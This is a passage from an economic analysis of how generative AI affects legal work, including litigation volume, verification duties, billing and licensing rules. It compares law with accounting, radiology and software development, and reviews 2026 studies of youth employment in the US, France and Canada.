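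Average litigation costs in large cases at Fortune 200 companies rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Lawyers hardly used classification software in those years, so the figures show how costs changed as documents multiplied but don't measure what the software saved. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show causation.

Contracts have grown too. Merger agreements grew from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016, or 4.7% a year. That is close to the 5.6% annual growth that would offset a 24% saving in lawyers' time over five years. But an extra page that AI drafts from a template takes less of a lawyer's time than earlier pages did. The legal scholar John Coates considers the added length a useful response to new legal risks, while others argue that German contracts work about as well with fewer words.

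The arms race has limits because courts cap the length of briefs, judges have only so much time, and a company needs time to understand the contract it signs. If a court holds both sides in the contest model to the amount of work they do today, a 40% saving in time per unit of work cuts their hours by 40%.

Generative AI also creates work by making lawsuits cheaper to start. Curl and colleagues cite a rough forecast by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that litigation will grow two- to fivefold. Debt collection shows how little of this work might go to lawyers. Worledge and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies that buy old debts may use AI to file more suits. Only 6% of defendants in such cases in Los Angeles respond, so most suits are uncontested and need little of a lawyer's time. The extra work falls instead on the court's staff, who handle up to 30,000 requests for default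 judgment a year at about four minutes each, or up to 2,000 hours in all. If filings doubled and the staff did not grow, they would have two minutes per case.

When Lexis added unpublished opinions, people had to read them. AI can help read the text that AI produces, so reading time no longer has to grow in proportion to the number of pages.

Nobody has measured how much legal work is adversarial. If half of it is, and both sides put all the time they save on it back into the same disputes, a 40% time saving would cut total hours by 20%. Solo lawyers who handle simple wills and uncontested divorces would lose a far larger share of their hours than firms that handle large lawsuits.

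### Who answers for the result

The lawyer's duty to check carries over, but checking generative AI takes more work. With classification software, a lawyer could check a random sample of the rejected documents. She has to check every citation in an AI-drafted brief, because a court can punish her for a single invented case. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* cites a study in which 85% of the public defenders interviewed doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

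Lawyers may also spend the time they save on doing the work better. Of the Los Angeles cases that Worledge and colleagues audited, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the judgment, and 32% had errors that the company suing over the debt should have corrected first. Trained research assistants working without time pressure took 14.1 minutes per case, compared with four minutes for the court. On the requirements that involved the most searching, students with the AI assistant made up to 62% fewer errors. A court with that tool could keep all its attorneys and catch more mistakes.

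### Billing and speed

Remus and Levy gave three reasons why law firms resisted technology: clients paid by the hour, partners paid for new systems out of their own profits, and many lawyers disliked technology. Firms now report that lawyers are asking for AI tools, so the dislike has faded. The cost to partners is small when a model does a whole assignment for a few dollars. Hourly billing remains, although some firms expect to change it soon. Companies' own legal departments don't bill by the hour, so they don't have this reason to resist.

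Adoption is much faster this time than Remus and Levy expected. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* cites a 2023 survey for the European Legal Tech Association in which 44% of respondents used generative AI every week, though people who answer such a survey are probably keener on the technology than most. In February 2026, Curl and colleagues still expected slow change because better models had not yet led to more reliable legal products. The low error rate of Astra for Law has since weakened that argument, but firms still need time to reorganize their work around the tools.

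The speed of the change matters most to graduates, because a firm can shrink without layoffs by hiring fewer of them. Suppose 20 of a firm's 100 associates leave each year and the firm normally replaces them all. If AI cuts the associate hours the firm needs by 24% over five years and its business doesn't grow, the firm hires about 15 graduates in the first year. If the same cut takes two years, it hires about seven.

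### Clients who skip the lawyer

Lawyers bought Lexis and discovery software, so any new demand those tools created went through lawyers. The closest earlier exception is LegalZoom's templates. Now anyone can describe a dispute to a chatbot and get a draft complaint, and the share of federal cases with a self-represented party has risen. This difference weakens the optimists' argument more than any other, because cheaper legal help may well reach millions of people who need it without creating more work for lawyers.

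State laws against practicing law without a license slow the spread of legal help from nonlawyers and software. New York has a check-box form for answering debt suits, but it asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", a doctrine about unreasonable delay. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form. It won a court order protecting that help as free speech, but an appeals court overturned it. Customers, trademark lawyers and a state bar have brought cases against LegalZoom since 2011. Curl and colleagues expect this legal uncertainty to discourage companies from offering legal AI to the public. Details that users give to a commercial model also may not be protected by lawyer-client privilege.

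The rules are changing in different directions in different states. Arizona lets people who aren't lawyers own law firms, and the number of businesses it has authorized rose from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah tightened its similar program, and the number there fell from 39 to 11. Experts interviewed by Work Shift did not expect people without law degrees to take over lawyers' work soon.

Small firms could win some of these clients by charging less. A 2017 study by the software company Clio, cited by Curl and colleagues, found that lawyers at small firms did 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day and collected payment for 1.6 hours, at an average of $260 an hour. They spent the rest of the day finding clients, sending bills and running the office. If AI halved that time, they could do about 5.2 hours of billable work and collect payment for about 3.6. They could then charge $116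 an hour and still earn $416 a day, if enough new clients came at that price.

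## How far the legal record applies to other professions

Software has also taken over part of the work of accountants, radiologists and software developers. Whether law's history applies to them depends on which features of law shaped that history, and five seem to matter. Lawyers need a license, answer personally for their mistakes, and in a dispute face an opponent who responds to whatever they do. They mostly charge by the hour, and clients pay for the time of juniors who are still learning.

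Licensing keeps work inside a profession, but it doesn't make clients buy more of it. Liability limits how many hours software can save, because somebody has to check the result. Responding to opponents uses up the time saved, and billing by the hour slows adoption.

| Feature | Law | Auditing | Radiology | Software development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License | Yes | Yes, to sign an audit | Yes | No |
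| A named person answers for errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| An opponent answers each move | In disputes | No | No | Only in security work |
| Fees depend on time | Mostly | Less: often a fixed fee | No: a fee per scan | Rarely |
| Who pays for beginners | Clients | Clients | Mostly public funds | The employer |

*The entries describe the United States.*

### Spreadsheets and accounting

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. Before that, business plans were done on paper, and changing one assumption meant recalculating every figure that depended on it. If a price rise in January affected five lines of a monthly plan, such as revenue, profit and cash, a clerk had to recalculate 60 figures for the year. A spreadsheet stores the formulas, so the computer updates the figures at once.

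Jacob Goldstein reported in a 2015 episode of NPR's *Planet Money* that the United States had about 400,000 fewer bookkeepers and accounting clerks and about 600,000 more accountants than in 1980. Spreadsheets can't account for the whole change, because payroll and bookkeeping programs also took over clerks' work in those years.

Lower costs affected demand for bookkeeping and analysis differently. A company needs only one set of books however cheap bookkeeping becomes, but a manager who can find out in a minute how a higher rent would affect profits will ask many more questions. In Bessen's terms, the elasticity of demand was probably near zero for bookkeeping and above 1 for analysis.

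A forecaster in 1980 who relied on the growth in the number of lawyers would have correctly expected more accountants, but would have had no warning of what would happen to bookkeeping clerks. In law firms, first-year associates did the routine reading and moved on to other tasks when that work went elsewhere. Bookkeeping was a separate occupation, and most bookkeepers could not become accountants without going back to college. Their position was more like that of contract lawyers.

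The large accounting firms look much more like large law firms: they have partners at the top and many juniors whose time clients pay for. PwC, one of the four largest, took on about 1,300 graduates in Britain in 2025, about 200 fewer than the year before. In the United States, it planned to cut entry-level hiring by 32%, from 3,242 in its 2025 financial year to 2,197 in 2028, according to an internal presentation that Business Insider described in August 2025. By comparison, law firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 7.5% fewer graduates from the class of 2025.

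Gizmodo reports that PwC's global chairman dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026 because the firm now had AI. But PwC made that plan in 2021, when the biggest American law firms took an unusually large number of graduates, and by 2025 it had already added more than two thirds of the 100,000. A PwC spokesperson also blamed the American cut partly on unusually low staff turnover, which leaves a firm with fewer places to fill, with or without AI.

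If accounting firms cut juniors faster than law firms, fees would be a likely cause, since a firm that charges a fixed price for an audit keeps whatever it saves on staff. One firm's plans are weak evidence for this, but the difference is in the expected direction.

### Radiologists after 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to much of today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that software would read scans better than radiologists within five years.

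In 2025, nine years after Hinton spoke, American programs offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology, 4% more than the year before, according to Mousa (2025) in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, though inflation accounts for most of that rise. The Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Lohr (2025) in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

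Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, teaching, and talking to patients and other doctors. Software that halved the reading time would save 18% of their hours, and hospitals would then need to do 22% more scans to keep them equally busy.

Growth of that size has happened before, in radiology. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images in the 2000s, radiologists could read scans faster. Mousa reports that imaging exams per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Doctors order more scans when the results come back the same day, and better machines gave them more reasons to do so. Price had little to do with the growth, since insurers pay most of the bill.

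A forecast based on law's record would have been more accurate about radiology than Hinton's, although partly for the wrong reasons. Both professions require a license and hold a person responsible for mistakes, and in both the software handled only a limited share of the work. Radiology has no opposing side to use up the savings, as law does, so its extra work came from doctors and patients who wanted more scans.

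Radiology trainees also have a protection that new lawyers lack. Public funds, mainly from Medicare, pay for much of American residents' training, so a hospital saves little by training fewer of them. A law firm that doubts it will need its first-year associates can cut the next class within months.

The radiology record has the same weakness as the legal record because it also comes from narrow tools. Most products that American regulators had cleared by 2025 looked for one kind of problem in one kind of scan, such as bleeding in the brain. They resembled classification software more than a model that drafts the whole report. The growth in the number of radiologists up to 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the effects of tools that do more.

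### Software developers

Software development has almost none of the five features. Nobody needs a license to write code, and an employer rather than a client usually pays for a beginner's mistakes. Checking is also faster than in law, because a program can run thousands of automatic tests on new code in minutes, while a lawyer has to open each cited case. The formula for AI drafts in law gave a time saving of 1 − 0.30 − 0.73 × 0.20, or about 55%, assuming a checking time of 30%, a repair time of 20% and a 27% chance that the draft needs no repair. Cutting the checking time to 10% would raise the saving to about 75%.

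This suggests that AI will probably reach developers faster and that beginners will have less protection. In August 2025, the first version of a Stanford study of payroll records found that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Older developers did not lose jobs in the same way. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports a similar split by age among customer service representatives.

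Canadian data suggest another cause. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that, according to a Statistics Canada study, the hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% in the six months before November 2022 to 1.9% in the six months before August 2026. But the rate had already fallen from above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the study's authors, thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic and then adjusted.

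Overhiring explains why the rate fell from 5% to 2.5%, since that happened before ChatGPT was released. It explains the later fall less well, because firms should have worked off a surplus from 2021 well before 2026. It also doesn't explain why young developers lost jobs while older ones kept theirs, unless firms find it easier to stop hiring than to lay people off. That is plausible, and American law firms did the same after 2008.

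A forecast of junior hiring in software based on the legal record would have been wrong. Lawyers adopted computerized research slowly, it saved them little, and clients covered most of beginners' salaries, but none of this was true of programming.

### Young workers in three countries

Employment data that cover all occupations avoid the problem of choosing the right profession to compare. Three large studies in 2026, one each for the United States, France and Canada, reached conclusions that look incompatible.

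Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any time. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, using ratings that GPT-4 had produced. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell about 11%. In the other three it grew about 10%. Their main figure comes from dividing one by the other:

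1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Employment among young workers in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their peers'. Roughly half of that gap comes from growth elsewhere rather than from lost jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample rose by about 6%.

The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, according to a classification of requests to the model Claude. In occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. The pattern remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and computer occupations, so programmers alone don't account for it.

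They call these facts descriptive and list several problems. Exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, which could mean that the market for graduates weakened for another reason, or that AI affects the jobs graduates do. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it includes only firms that stayed in it throughout.

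The strongest objection is about timing. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell steeply, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. They argue that employment declined later because firms had frozen hiring and didn't replace people who left. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap has kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked.

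That answer is weaker than it looks, because people leave this age group by getting older. Suppose 25 people a year start work at 22 and leave the group when they turn 26, so that it has 100 members. If employers cut their intake to 20 in 2022 and keep it there, that single cut shrinks the group by five people a year for four years, to 80. In this example, widening counts against Iscenko and Millet only if it continues well into 2027.

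Their account explains the age pattern and the difference between kinds of AI use less well, since a general freeze wouldn't naturally produce either. AI probably caused some of the 19%, but the study can't show how much.

The French study, *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), combined official records of hires and departures with a survey of firms' use of AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell 28% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in exposed jobs. The most exposed occupations include translators, interpreters, journalists and people who do economic or financial studies.

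Departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least. A group of 1,000 young employees in exposed jobs might have had 25 people joining and 25 leaving each month. After the change, 18 would join and about 19 would leave, so the group would lose about 15 people a year, or 1.5%. Hiring can therefore fall by more than a quarter while employment stays almost unchanged. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

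It is also unclear which change came first. Employers may have stopped hiring, so people with jobs held on to them. Or people may have become reluctant to leave, so fewer jobs opened up, as PwC said of its American offices.

Using surveys of workers going back to 2006, Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had much reduced hiring or increased departures, even among young workers or in the jobs it considered easiest for AI to replace. Among people aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3.0% in the jobs easiest to replace.

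| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Payroll records | Official records of contracts | Surveys of workers |
| Ages | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
| What changed | Number employed | Permanent hires | Hiring rate |
| More exposed jobs | −11% | −28% | −6% |
| Less exposed jobs | +10% | −7.5% | −18% |

*Changes from about November 2022 to mid-2026 (March 2026 for France). The rows compare exposed with unexposed jobs inside each country; the sizes are not comparable between countries.*

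The bottom row explains much of the disagreement. In the United States the less exposed jobs were doing well, which makes the exposed ones look bad by comparison. In Canada the less exposed jobs were doing worse than the exposed ones. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the weakness in Canada's youth job market since 2023 was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in shops, restaurants and similar places, which AI hardly affects, and only the Canadian age band includes them. Mehdi also mentions tariffs and rapid population growth. If these depressed hiring in unexposed jobs, the comparison would hide an effect of AI on the exposed ones.

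Survey data are also less precise. If the survey covered 5,000 young people in a group and 3% had just found jobs, chance could move that rate by about a quarter of a point either way. A measured fall from 3.2% to 3.0% could therefore be due to chance, or the real fall could be larger.

Other Canadian research also points toward hiring. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, while people left jobs in those occupations at about the same rate as in others. But it dates the rise in risk from after 2019, too early for generative AI to have started it.

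The three studies suggest that overall employment has held up and that any change has appeared in the hiring of beginners. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) adds that no study can yet determine AI's total effect, because little time has passed and few firms use it much.

These studies also provide less evidence about the licensed professions than people often assume. American lawyers spend four years in college and three in law school, so few of them start work before 25, and radiologists finish their training in their thirties. An analysis of workers aged 22 to 25 includes hardly any lawyers or radiologists, though it does include paralegals, junior accountants and programmers. If law firms had stopped hiring law graduates in 2024, the 19% figure would barely have changed.

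### Where law is a good guide

The share of the work that software can do matters more than any of the five features. Law's growth during the first two waves is a reasonable guide for an occupation whose new tool does a small part of the job, as scan-reading software did for radiologists. If the tool can do most of the job, neither the task model nor law's history gives a reason to expect the same result.

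Where the share is large, the most useful part of the legal record is its evidence about opponents. Tax advisers who argue with a revenue authority and security engineers who defend systems against attackers face people with the same tools, so they can expect to put some of the time they save into a harder contest. Auditors and translators have no such opponents, so the effect on them depends mainly on whether customers want much more of the product at a lower price. A company buys a legally required audit once a year, but people might want translations of millions of documents that nobody translates now. Even so, more translation needn't mean more translators, because customers can get it from a chatbot, much as people now draft their own legal complaints.

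The legal record is most misleading for people whose whole job is the routine part of a profession's work. The legal profession's overall growth obscured what happened to contract lawyers. Bookkeepers are a clearer precedent for medical coders, claims processors and others in that position, including most paralegals.

Generative AI's effect on beginners depends on who pays while they learn. In law and accounting, clients have paid, so a junior's job depends on what clients will accept on a bill. Employers of young programmers pay for the training themselves and can stop as soon as a model does the work more cheaply. Hospitals can keep training radiologists even if they might not have chosen to fund that training themselves.
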